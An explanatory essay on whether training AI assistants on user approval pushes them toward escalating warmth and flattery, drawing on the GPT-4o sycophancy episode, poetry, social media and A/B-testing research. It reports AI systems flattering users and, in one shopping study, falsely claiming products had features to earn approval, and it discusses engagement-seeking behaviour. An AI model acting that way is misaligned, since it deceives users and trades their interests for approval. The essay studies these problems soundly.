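Most of the preference data came from trained annotators rather than regular users. Someone who reads an assistant's answers all day may tire of its habits sooner than users do. Meta consistently asked its annotators to flag templated answers, which repeat a phrase or pattern from other conversations, such as "OMG" or "mind blown". Such complaints push an assistant towards varied answers more than towards intense ones.

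Users' own reactions had a smaller role. Nie and colleagues judged models of those reactions unsuitable as a direct reward. They used two of them, which predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, only to help choose training examples. The Love experiment, by contrast, used predicted hearts directly as a reward. Regular users' fading reactions could therefore affect the character models less directly, through the choice of training examples.

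Short tests can also make progress look greater than it is. Meta compared each new version with its predecessor for seven days. Suppose each of eight releases raises engagement by 4 per cent in its first week, but half of that gain comes from novelty and soon fades. Compounding the test results would give a total gain of 37 per cent, while the lasting gain would be 17 per cent.

To test the prediction of escalation, researchers could show newcomers and regular users the same pairs of milder and stronger answers. If regular users chose the stronger answer no more often than newcomers did, adaptation wouldn't be shifting feedback towards stronger answers. Researchers would need to randomly assign how long people use the assistant, because those who stay by choice may have liked strong praise from the start. About 220 independent choices in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting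 a difference as large as 0.52 against 0.65 in the rate of choosing the stronger answer.

### One user and an assistant with a memory

An assistant that learned from the novelist's own reactions could adjust as her standard rose. Adaptation predicts that, within their relationship, its praise would become stronger if she missed the warmth she was used to, or more varied if she had only tired of one kind of comment.

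Clicks are probably too rare to train an assistant for one person. At the Meta AI rate of about one heart per thousand messages, someone who receives 20 answers a day would give one about every 50 days. The system would need a more frequent signal, such as whether the person replies within ten minutes, which Nie and colleagues used to measure whether a user continued the conversation. A quick reply is more a sign of wanting than of liking, so the system might learn to keep the person talking without making the conversation more pleasing.

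Memory alone doesn't seem to make an assistant more appealing. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants an assistant that could draw on their earlier conversations. These participants noticed, rating its memory 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among people whose assistant couldn't. But they didn't find it more engaging, likeable or helpful. The comparison doesn't test the prediction, because the assistant could use what people had told it but didn't learn from their ratings.

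An assistant might also become more intense by imitating itself. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so the assistant gained nothing by using them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to language models strongly mimicking the style of the conversation so far. An assistant that remembers months of its own praise might copy and exaggerate it in the same way, even if the novelist hasn't adapted.

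A fair test would therefore compare two assistants with the same memory, only one of which learns from its user's reactions. If, after several months, the learning assistant's praise were no stronger and no more varied than the other's, the prediction would be wrong.

### Tasks with checkable results

Adaptation should have little effect when a program checks the answer, because the user's boredom doesn't affect the result of the check. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that if a reward based on objective correctness favours bad answers, the likely cause is a badly specified check rather than people's preferences.

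If developers reward an assistant both for code that passes a test and for approval, adaptation can still change the compliments around the code without changing the code.

The prediction would be wrong if assistants trained only on test results still became more effusive or more novel as their users gained experience with them. In that case, people's reactions would have to be influencing training some other way, perhaps through the tasks developers choose.

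### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of approval training is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

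The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also reports that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory does so in general.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

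OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is good evidence that short-term approval can mislead a developer, but not that adaptation caused the flattery. Neither of OpenAI's two statements reports that users had tired of milder praise, or that long-standing users preferred stronger praise than newcomers did.

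A simpler explanation is that many people like being agreed with from their first conversation onward. If a developer adds a signal that reflects this taste and weakens the signal that restrained flattery, flattery can jump in a single update even if no one has adapted. How people rate answers may also contribute. Nie and colleagues found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, and they link this habit to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters would, because they believe the mistakes in their questions.

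The case for adaptation would be stronger if flattery had risen steadily over time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it didn't report in its statements how sycophantic each version was. A more direct test would be to repeat the April training with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from newcomers only. If the resulting model were just as sycophantic, adaptation wouldn't be needed to explain the episode. We also can't tell whether the flattery would have lost its appeal, because OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

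## Have people and systems rewarded by reactions escalated?

Poets, newspapers and social media users depended on other people's reactions long before AI assistants did. Researchers have found that poetry became more unpredictable over the centuries, that headlines became angrier, and that likes encourage people to post more outrage. None of them has shown that audiences' fading reactions caused these changes.

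To show that boredom caused escalation, a researcher would need to find, in the same case, that people reacted less and less to the same output, that producers responded to those reactions, and that the outputs then became stronger or newer. The last finding proves little on its own, because it could have several causes other than boredom.

| Rival explanation | How outputs could become stronger or newer | What would distinguish it from adaptation |
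|---|---|---|
| Competition for attention | More producers try to stand out from each other | The rise follows the number of competitors, not how much the audience has already seen |
| Imitation | Producers copy whoever is most successful | The change spreads from successful producers to their followers |
| Cheaper production | Producers can afford effects or experiments that used to cost too much | The rise follows a fall in costs |
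| Changed audiences | New people arrive who liked stronger outputs from the start | Long-standing members of the audience still prefer what they used to |
| Ordinary learning | Producers gradually discover what people have always liked | The rise stops once they have found it |

### Five centuries of poetry

The psychologist Colin Martindale thought that boredom drives the whole history of art. He set out the theory and his main results in *Aesthetic Evolution* (1986), then argued for it at length in his 1990 book *The Clockwork Muse*. *The Muse and the Clockwork in the Clockwork Muse* (2015), a retrospective review, describes the theory as Darwinian, with artists supplying variation and audiences selecting what pleases them.

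Martindale argues that people prefer art with a medium amount of "arousal potential", meaning its power to stimulate them. A work can stimulate through its intensity, its meaning, or its novelty and complexity. As people get used to a style, it stimulates them less, so later artists have to add something. They soon run out of ways to add intensity, since a painting can only be so large and a poem can't be made louder. Meaning has a limit too, because painters who already paint the crucifixion can't choose a weightier subject. Martindale concludes that artists must rely mainly on novelty and complexity, so his theory predicts newer works more than stronger ones.

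Critics of earlier theories of this kind, including Wilhelm Wundt in 1904, objected that one generation's boredom shouldn't affect the next. Martindale replies that audiences don't change all at once. Nearly everyone who read French poetry on 2 January 1650 had been reading it the day before, and the few newcomers had to catch up with the majority's taste. But a newcomer who learns from others that a style is stale hasn't tired of it, so this reply relies partly on newcomers imitating existing readers.

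To test the theory, Martindale analysed 109 British poets born between 1490 and 1949. He divided the years into 23 periods and chose the poets with the most pages in the Oxford anthologies. He took the first eight lines of 50 random pages from each poet's collected works. A computer then calculated an index of unpredictability from seven measures of the text, including average word length, the share of words that appeared only once and variation in phrase length.

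The index rose almost in a straight line. Martindale's test statistics imply that this trend accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation between poets. The index rose even among the neoclassical poets, who claimed to value order and simplicity. *The laws governing the history of poetry*, a later chapter, extends the analysis to 170 poets born from 1290 onwards and again reports support for the theory.

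The English language was changing over the same centuries, so Martindale repeated the analysis on the *Annual Register*, a yearly summary of world events. He found no trend between 1770 and 1970. This is a useful check, but it covers only one publication and misses the first few centuries of the poetry. The choice of poets could also exaggerate how fast poetry changed, because anthology editors may favour poets who broke with their predecessors.

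Martindale also counted words associated with dreams, sensations and irrational thought. These became more common while a style lasted and less common when a new style replaced it. He thinks poets have to use stranger and stranger images until a new style gives them fresh material, and then even obvious remarks are new. He jokes that when Wordsworth first brought leech gatherers into poetry, he didn't need to say anything interesting about them. Changing styles is like the novelist's assistant switching from praising her dialogue to praising her plotting, instead of praising her dialogue more strongly.

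Other arts gave weaker results. People without artistic training rated 80 Italian paintings from four centuries. They found the later paintings more stimulating, but the trend accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation. Ratings of 252 musical themes rose steadily in Britain and Germany and almost steadily in France, but in Italy they rose and then fell. Martindale suggests that the ratings fell there because later Italian composers were writing popular operas for much larger audiences.

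That explanation poses a problem for the escalation argument. Martindale expects novelty to rise fastest when artists ignore the public and work for each other, because artists see more art than the public does and like complexity more. If he is right, depending on mass approval slows the rise. An assistant trained on ordinary users' ratings depends on that kind of approval, more like a composer of popular operas than an avant-garde poet.

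Martindale's results are good evidence that British poetry became less predictable, but not that readers' boredom caused it. His evidence for boredom comes from laboratory experiments with repeated pictures and sounds, not from the readers of these poets. He also did not measure how poets responded to readers. He notes himself that people expect artists to produce original work, so poets might have competed to be different even if nobody was bored.

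The theory is also hard to refute, because Martindale attributes declines in complexity to social chaos, censorship or a shortage of talent. When women's clothes became simpler, he argued that they revealed more of the wearer, who supplied the missing stimulation. But he also predicts that styles should change faster where people see them more often, so living-room furniture should change faster than bedroom furniture. Testing this could separate boredom from most other explanations. He offers ancient Egyptian painting, much of it sealed in tombs, as an example of slow change, but one example is not a systematic test.

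### Likes and moral outrage

On social media, researchers can see the reaction to each post and what the author does next. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court. The others had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane, and were less politically engaged. The team trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage.

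When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on the next day they tweeted. Brady and colleagues adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets got. The effect is small, but the researchers think it could add up across a large network or for people with many followers.

It was also smaller for people who had been tweeting longer. This fits ordinary learning, in which people discover what gets likes and then settle into a habit.

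The team then ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one on a simulated Twitter. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it more and more often (an odds ratio of 1.10, where 1 means no change). In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets and increasingly chose those (1.06). Likes can therefore make people calmer or angrier, depending on what the audience rewards.

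Participants also imitated their new network. Before posting anything, they scrolled through 12 of its tweets. In the first experiment, people whose feed was mostly outraged favoured outrage by about five to one in their first choice, before they had received any likes. Likes then changed their behaviour less than that of people who had seen a neutral feed.

These experiments provide the best evidence here that producers respond to reactions. Neither they nor the Twitter analysis shows that the audience adapted. Likes in the experiments came from a fixed rule, and the Twitter analysis didn't test whether equally outraged tweets got fewer likes over time. The program only sorted tweets into outraged and not outraged, so it could detect people expressing outrage more often, but not becoming more extreme.

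### Twenty years of headlines

There is a long record of newspapers' output but little evidence about their readers. In *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022) used language models to label 23 million headlines from 47 American news outlets. The table shows how much the share of headlines with each emotion changed between 2000 and 2019.

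| Emotion | Change in share of headlines |
|---|---|
| Fear | +150% |
| Anger | +104% |
| Sadness | +54% |
| Disgust | +29% |
| Neutral | −30% |

Joyful headlines became more common until 2010 and then less common, so headlines didn't simply become more emotional in every way.

The labels for individual headlines are unreliable. The program matched human labels only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing, though pairs of people agreed only 36 per cent of the time. Simulations suggested that averages over many thousands of headlines would still reveal most trends. The results were also very similar for the 18 outlets with headlines from every year, so the arrival of angrier outlets can't explain the whole change.

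Rozado and colleagues found signs that the trends shifted around 2010, although 20 yearly figures are too few to be confident about that. Facebook added its like button and Twitter its retweet button in 2009, and news companies soon began testing dozens of versions of a headline to see which got the most clicks. The researchers suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that outlets learned from this data that negative headlines spread further.

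If so, editors were responding to readers' reactions, but readers may not have tired of calmer headlines. Angry headlines may always have attracted more clicks, and editors may only then have found out. Social media also brought outlets a different audience and made each headline compete with everyone else's. The news may have become worse, or outlets may have had political reasons to sound angrier. Old headline tests could help separate these explanations. If readers adapted, equally angry headlines should have gained fewer extra clicks over the years, whereas their advantage should have stayed about the same if editors were only learning what worked.

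### Have AI assistants become warmer?

AI assistants became warmer between 2023 and 2025. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 models released in those years the same 100 prompts. They had another model, GPT-4.1, score each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, the kind of warmth they varied in their trial. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

That is a rapid rise on a ten-point scale, but the prompts came from a set the team had designed to bring out this behaviour, and each model replied to each prompt only once. Little-used models also counted as much as popular ones, so the average user's experience may have changed more or less than the scores did.

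*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar pattern in records of real conversations. ChatGPT's messages became more humanlike over time, with more expressions such as "I am glad", while users treated ChatGPT like a person in a steady 20 to 30 per cent of their turns. This gives no sign that ChatGPT was merely matching increasingly warm users, but it doesn't show how much they enjoyed the conversations.

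### Flattery has not risen steadily

Sycophancy hasn't risen as clearly. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares models by release date and reports that the first few were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but the upward trend since 2024 is small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.136).

Some newer models resist pressure better than older ones. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tests whether models agree more when a user adds a confident "right?" to a question. Across 59 models in six families, the tag tended to increase agreement less in newer models (a correlation of −0.50 with release date). In five of the families, the newest models agreed less with the confident question than with a neutral one. Newer models are also usually more capable, so the trend may reflect better reasoning more than a change in what developers reward.

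Other comparisons show sycophancy both rising and falling between releases. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The paper also reports that tests of the same model only months apart can give completely different results, so small differences between releases may mean little.

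*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the personality of AI models, shows how quickly tone can change direction. The table compares three later OpenAI chat models with GPT-4o. A positive number means the trait is stronger than in GPT-4o.

| Trait | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier tone | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.14 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.11 | −0.14 | −0.05 |

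Friendliness fell sharply in GPT-5.1 and had only partly recovered by GPT-5.3. If OpenAI had been raising friendliness to offset its users' adaptation, each version should have been friendlier than the last.

### Why a rising trend doesn't reveal its cause

To illustrate the problem, suppose two developers each start with an assistant whose warmth is 3 out of 10. The first developer's users always prefer a warmth of 7, and each release closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The second developer matches its users' preference exactly, but adaptation raises that preference by 0.6 with every release.

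| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a fixed preference | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Following a rising preference | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 9.6 |

By the sixth release, the two assistants are almost equally warm, and with ordinary measurement error an observer could easily mistake one history for the other. The difference becomes obvious only later, when the first assistant is almost as warm as its users prefer and the second is still getting warmer. Three years of releases may therefore be too few to tell the two histories apart.

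Kirk and colleagues' own explanation, that companies train models on people's first impressions, is closer to the first developer's case. This explanation requires people to like warmth on the first day, but not to need more of it later. Other explanations are possible. Companies may copy a popular rival's style or deliberately choose a warmer personality, and the public may have started using assistants more for company.

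Some sycophancy doesn't come from approval training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 versions of models from five lineages, ranging from models not yet trained as assistants to final releases. Even the earliest versions tended to defer to a claim in the prompt. The habit of giving up a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent from those versions but present in every version with later training. A developer could therefore introduce this habit in a single round of training, before any user had time to adapt.

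### How escalation can reverse

If users dislike too much warmth, their ratings can stop it from rising. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, appeal peaked at a moderate warmth strength of 0.5, and the typical 2025 model was at 0.28. Raising the strength by 1 corresponded to about 2.4 points on their ten-point scale, so if warmth had kept rising by 0.95 points a year, the typical model would have passed the peak in about six months. Beyond that point, users' ratings should favour cooler answers. If warmth levelled off near the peak, that would be evidence that developers were following a fixed taste among users. If users' preferred strength rose as they gained experience, adaptation would be a better explanation.

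Developers can also reverse a trend on purpose, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that newer models agree with users less than ChatGPT-3.5 and the earlier model Davinci did, and credits deliberate measures by developers. The newer models took neutral positions more often, so part of the improvement may be a tendency to avoid taking sides.

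Reversals like these count against premise 4 of the escalation argument, that nothing stops the system. They don't refute the earlier premises, because users' ratings might still reward stronger praise even if developers keep it out of published models. Companies have also begun to let people choose between warmer and more professional personalities, so an assistant's default tone is now weaker evidence of what any one user receives.

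## Can feedback be collected so that adaptation distorts it less?

Adaptation can distort feedback in two ways. Newcomers may overrate charm that will wear off, while users who have tired of an assistant's manner may overrate anything stronger. Asking users to choose between two answers cancels out any loss of enjoyment that affects both answers equally, but it doesn't correct either error. Developers could instead change when they ask for feedback, what they ask about, or how much the response counts in training.

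### Measuring after people have got used to a change

Web companies test a change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with users who keep the old version. These tests typically last between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The effect of a change can shrink as its novelty wears off, which researchers call a novelty effect.

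Some novelty effects have causes other than hedonic adaptation. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's msn.com that replaced a button leading to Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 per cent, but the increase shrank quickly from day to day. The researchers think people were confused and kept clicking until they learned that the button had changed, and Microsoft stopped the test early.

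Running a test for longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the season and other updates also change how people respond. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google avoided this problem when it studied whether people learn to ignore search adverts. One group saw a new advertising set-up throughout the study, usually for about three months. Every day, Google also showed the new set-up to a fresh random sample of people who otherwise saw the old one. Both groups saw the same kind of adverts that day, so any difference in their clicks came from what they had seen before.

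The table uses invented numbers to show how the comparison works.

| Group | Adverts before today | Adverts today | Clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Old | Old | 10 |
| One-day sample | Old | New | 14 |
| Long-term group | New | New | 11 |

The new adverts immediately add four clicks, but people's learned response takes away three, so the lasting gain is one.

In ten such studies, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that whether people became more or less willing to click depended on the quality of the adverts they had already seen or clicked. Google later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half, and says this helped both users and the business.

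A developer could test a warm assistant in the same way, by comparing people who have used it for three months with people who use it for one day. The comparison would show how much of the assistant's appeal wears off, but not whether the long-term users enjoy it less or just rate it more strictly. The one-day users might also find the sudden change of personality jarring, which is less likely with adverts.

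How developers question regular users also matters. In the simple model, the novelist's reaction is the intensity of the praise minus her moving standard. Suppose one group of users always gets praise of 10 and another always gets praise of 3. Their reactions differ by 7 points in the first round but by less than 1 point in the tenth (1.3 against 0.4), because both groups have adapted. If the developer then shows both kinds of praise to someone from the first group, she still prefers the stronger kind by 7 points, because the milder kind falls far below her standard. Her choice shows how she would feel about a sudden change, but not whether she would have been worse off with milder praise all along. To find that out, the developer has to keep separate groups on separate versions.

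### Cheaper estimates of long-term effects

Google's method needs many groups of users and special software. Sadeghi and colleagues propose an estimate that uses only the two groups in an ordinary test:

$$\hat{\delta}_t = (T_t - T_1) - (C_t - C_1)$$

*T* is the average result for people with the new version and *C* is the average for people with the old one. The subscripts stand for the first period and a later period, *t*. Subtracting the control group's change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a holiday. It can't remove something that affected only one group, such as people enjoying a chatty assistant more at Christmas.

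The choice of control group also affects the estimate. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions became less engaging while the cold ones became more engaging, and the formula would combine the two changes into −6.8 points. That would exaggerate how much people tired of warmth, because the cold versions were also new to their users. A control group that keeps a familiar assistant would give a clearer estimate.

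*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) combines estimates from people who join a test on different days, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 100 simulations, its confidence intervals were half as wide as those from Google's method and about a third as wide as those from the two-group method. In Sadeghi and colleagues' own simulation, the two-group method was more precise than Google's, so the ranking may depend on how people join the test.

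### How often a short test misleads

Workshop participants agreed that novelty effects are common but that a short-term benefit rarely turns into a long-term harm. They disagreed about how often novelty effects change a company's decision. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), by a team at Netflix, compared estimates based on 14 days of data with the effects measured after 63 days. The conclusions agreed about 95 per cent of the time, but the early estimates identified only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes that clearly helped after 63 days.

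Sigerson and colleagues list several cases in which the early result pointed the wrong way.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait | Views rose by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
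| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the comparison group after three months |

Workshop participants thought that published accounts exaggerate how common reversals are, because reversals are more interesting. Still, some reversals involved clickbait and trashy videos, which, like flattery, attract people without serving them well. A short test may therefore be less reliable for an assistant's charm than for an ordinary change to a website.

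### Asking again once people know the outcome

Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation is partly predicting how the advice will turn out, so an assistant can raise its rating by making the user too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tries to remove this incentive by showing evaluators a likely outcome before they rate the advice. Another language model produces this outcome by simulating what happens after a user acts on the advice. The simulation doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

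Liang and colleagues tested the idea on assistants that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. Language models also played the users and evaluators during training. In the shopping task, buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product without a required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when £400 would have been enough scored 0.8. Training on immediate ratings made users more satisfied, but the average score of their decisions fell below zero. One assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

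The team then asked 200 people to shop with one of two assistants.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one gave much worse advice. This is strong evidence that early approval can hide a bad result.

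This work is much weaker evidence about adaptation. The hindsight was simulated during training, and in the study with people it consisted of information that buyers received in the same session. The researchers assigned the buyers their requirements, and nobody lived with a television for months. The method corrected false hopes about the product, but the study was too short for anyone to tire of the assistant.

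A developer could try to simulate the novelist's third month with an assistant, but would need real long-term ratings to check whether the simulated boredom was accurate. For some tasks, the developer can collect real feedback after time has passed. For example, a week after suggesting a change to a scene, the assistant could ask the novelist whether she had kept it.

Training with hindsight barely changed sycophancy in a separate test. The original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the model trained with hindsight 0.667, where lower is better. The test was demanding because all the extra training concerned shopping, but the result suggests that training an assistant to give honest product advice doesn't necessarily make it much less sycophantic in general.

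### Asking about usefulness separately

Developers could also ask people whether an answer helped them, separately from whether they enjoyed it. In the British trial, helpfulness ratings stayed stable while the appeal of warmth declined. Asking about each feature of a tool separately can show which one causes a change. Long and colleagues did this and could trace their writing tool's gain in usefulness to prompt editing.

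The next table uses invented numbers to show how a single overall rating could favour escalation. Suppose the novelist rates a specific comment and an effusive one in her first week, and similar comments in her third month.

| Comment | Usefulness | Enjoyment | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% weight on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, first week | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| Effusive, first week | 7 | 9 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
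| Specific, third month | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Effusive, third month | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.2 |

If enjoyment and usefulness are weighted equally, her fading enjoyment makes the effusive but less useful comment score higher in the third month. Giving usefulness more weight keeps the specific comment ahead. To do this, the developer must either collect the two ratings separately or ask her to ignore her enjoyment when she gives a single rating.

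The British trial suggests that people can make the distinction, but the shopping study showed that their judgements of usefulness can still be wrong. Asking people about results after they have acted on the advice would address both problems.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) lists asking people to state their preferences and relying on signals that take thought or effort to give among its options. Users are less likely to give such signals on impulse, but fewer are likely to respond, so those who do may be unusually pleased, annoyed or patient.

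### Rewarding enough instead of more

A developer could also cap the reward once an answer is pleasing enough. Whether this prevents escalation depends on whether people's reactions to similar answers fade over time.

In the simplest version of the earlier model, the penalty for strong praise leads a short-sighted system to choose an intensity of 10 in every round. Suppose the developer now counts the novelist's reaction only up to 5 points.

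| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her standard | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Chosen praise | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Her reaction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The cap halves the praise at first, but the system then needs stronger praise each round to earn the same 5 points, so it escalates until the praise is as strong as it would have been without a cap. Requiring a system to keep users adequately pleased can therefore cause escalation where simple maximisation would not.

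The cap works better with a score that doesn't fade. A reward model trained on first impressions would keep giving praise of 5 the same score, so training wouldn't push the system to praise more. Developers could also cap approval at an adequate level and use independent checks or ratings of usefulness to choose among the answers that reach it.

Another option is to give momentary reactions less weight. If the novelist's reaction counts for 30 per cent as much, the system in the simplest version chooses praise of 3 in every round. In the version with diminishing returns, praise still rises, but from about 1 to 3 instead of from 1.75 to 10. In Meta's experiment with predicted hearts, the assistant's helpfulness also fell less when the hearts had a smaller weight.

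Both methods have a drawback when pleasure is part of the task. If a passable joke already reaches the cap, the system gets no extra reward for a wonderful one. The developer also has to decide how much enjoyment is enough, and users may disagree.

### Why return visits are a poor substitute

Return visits are a tempting measure because companies can count them without asking users for ratings. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people have done what they came for. OpenAI also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

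One charming answer may earn a thumbs-up, but people will probably leave an assistant that keeps disappointing them. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* reports that a podcast recommender performed substantially better when its designers optimised it for outcomes over weeks or months. Facebook's notification test shows that annoying people less can eventually make them use a service more.

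But a return visit can reflect wanting without liking, and the two diverged for some people in the British trial. If the novelist returns on Monday because she missed the assistant all weekend, a system rewarded for visits gets the same reward as if it had helped her finish a chapter. The American study of sycophantic assistants suggests that such a system could also gain visits by making other people seem less satisfying.

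The evidence for this problem is limited because warmth produced this split in only a few more people and the trial didn't measure voluntary return visits. But a few people can strongly influence a reward based on visits. If four people in a hundred visit three times a day and the rest visit every other day, those four make 20 per cent of the visits.

Poor service can also increase use for a while. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* points out that worse search results make people search more at first, before some of them give up on the search engine. Someone who returns three times to fix the same mistake may look more loyal than someone who got a good answer straight away.

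Even without these problems, return visits are hard to learn from. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) note that these visits are sparse and only weakly connected to any one recommendation. Developers therefore look for early signals that predict return visits, but a system can exploit those signals. In one workshop participant's example, a company finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. This would increase activity on day 7 but might not make anyone more likely to stay.

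Return visits are more useful as a warning than as a reward. If visits rise while people's ratings of those visits fall, the developer should find out why before training the assistant to increase return visits.

### What later ratings miss

Long studies are expensive, and their results arrive late. According to the workshop, a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. By the time a developer has measured how people feel after three months, the assistant may have changed several times. Large platforms run tens of thousands of tests a year and can't study each one for that long, but a few long studies can show which short-term measures to trust.

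A bad change can look good when unhappy users leave. Suppose 80 users rate an assistant 8 and another 20 rate it 3, for an average of 7. If the 20 unhappy users leave, the average rises to 8 without anyone liking the assistant more.

Simionato and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a simulation in which a service adds adverts between streams. The adverts raised clicks per active user by 0.32 in the first week, but the estimated long-term effect was only 0.02. When the researchers also counted the clicks lost because people stopped using the service, the total effect on expected future clicks was −0.70. Developers can count a missing click as zero, but a missing rating is harder to interpret, because the novelist may have left out of boredom or because she had finished her book.

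Later ratings also depend on what people remember. In the earlier song experiment, people regained their enjoyment of a chorus they had tired of after researchers asked them to recall other musicians. The novelist might base her rating of three months of feedback on one brilliant suggestion or one humiliating mistake. The developer would depend less on her memory if it collected brief ratings while she used the system and then asked her about the result.

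A writer's standards can also change over time. After a year with an assistant, she may have learned to like the kind of prose it writes. Her approval could then be sincere and well informed, but it wouldn't be a neutral test of whether the assistant had improved her writing. An editor who doesn't use the assistant could give a second opinion, but may want a different book from the one she is trying to write.

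### When a brief pleasure is enough

A brief pleasure may be all that someone wants from entertainment. If the novelist asks for a limerick and laughs, the limerick has succeeded, even if she has forgotten it by the next day. Rating it three months later would unfairly favour memorable or instructive jokes over merely funny ones. It would be better to ask whether she enjoyed it when she first heard it, and to let the assistant tell a different one next time.

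Warmth can also be entertainment. Someone who chats with a witty assistant for fun loses nothing just because the wit becomes less amusing after a month, as long as they can easily stop chatting. But when the novelist asks whether to sign a publishing contract, charm might make her enjoy the advice more, and her first reaction would then be a poor guide to whether the assistant served her well.
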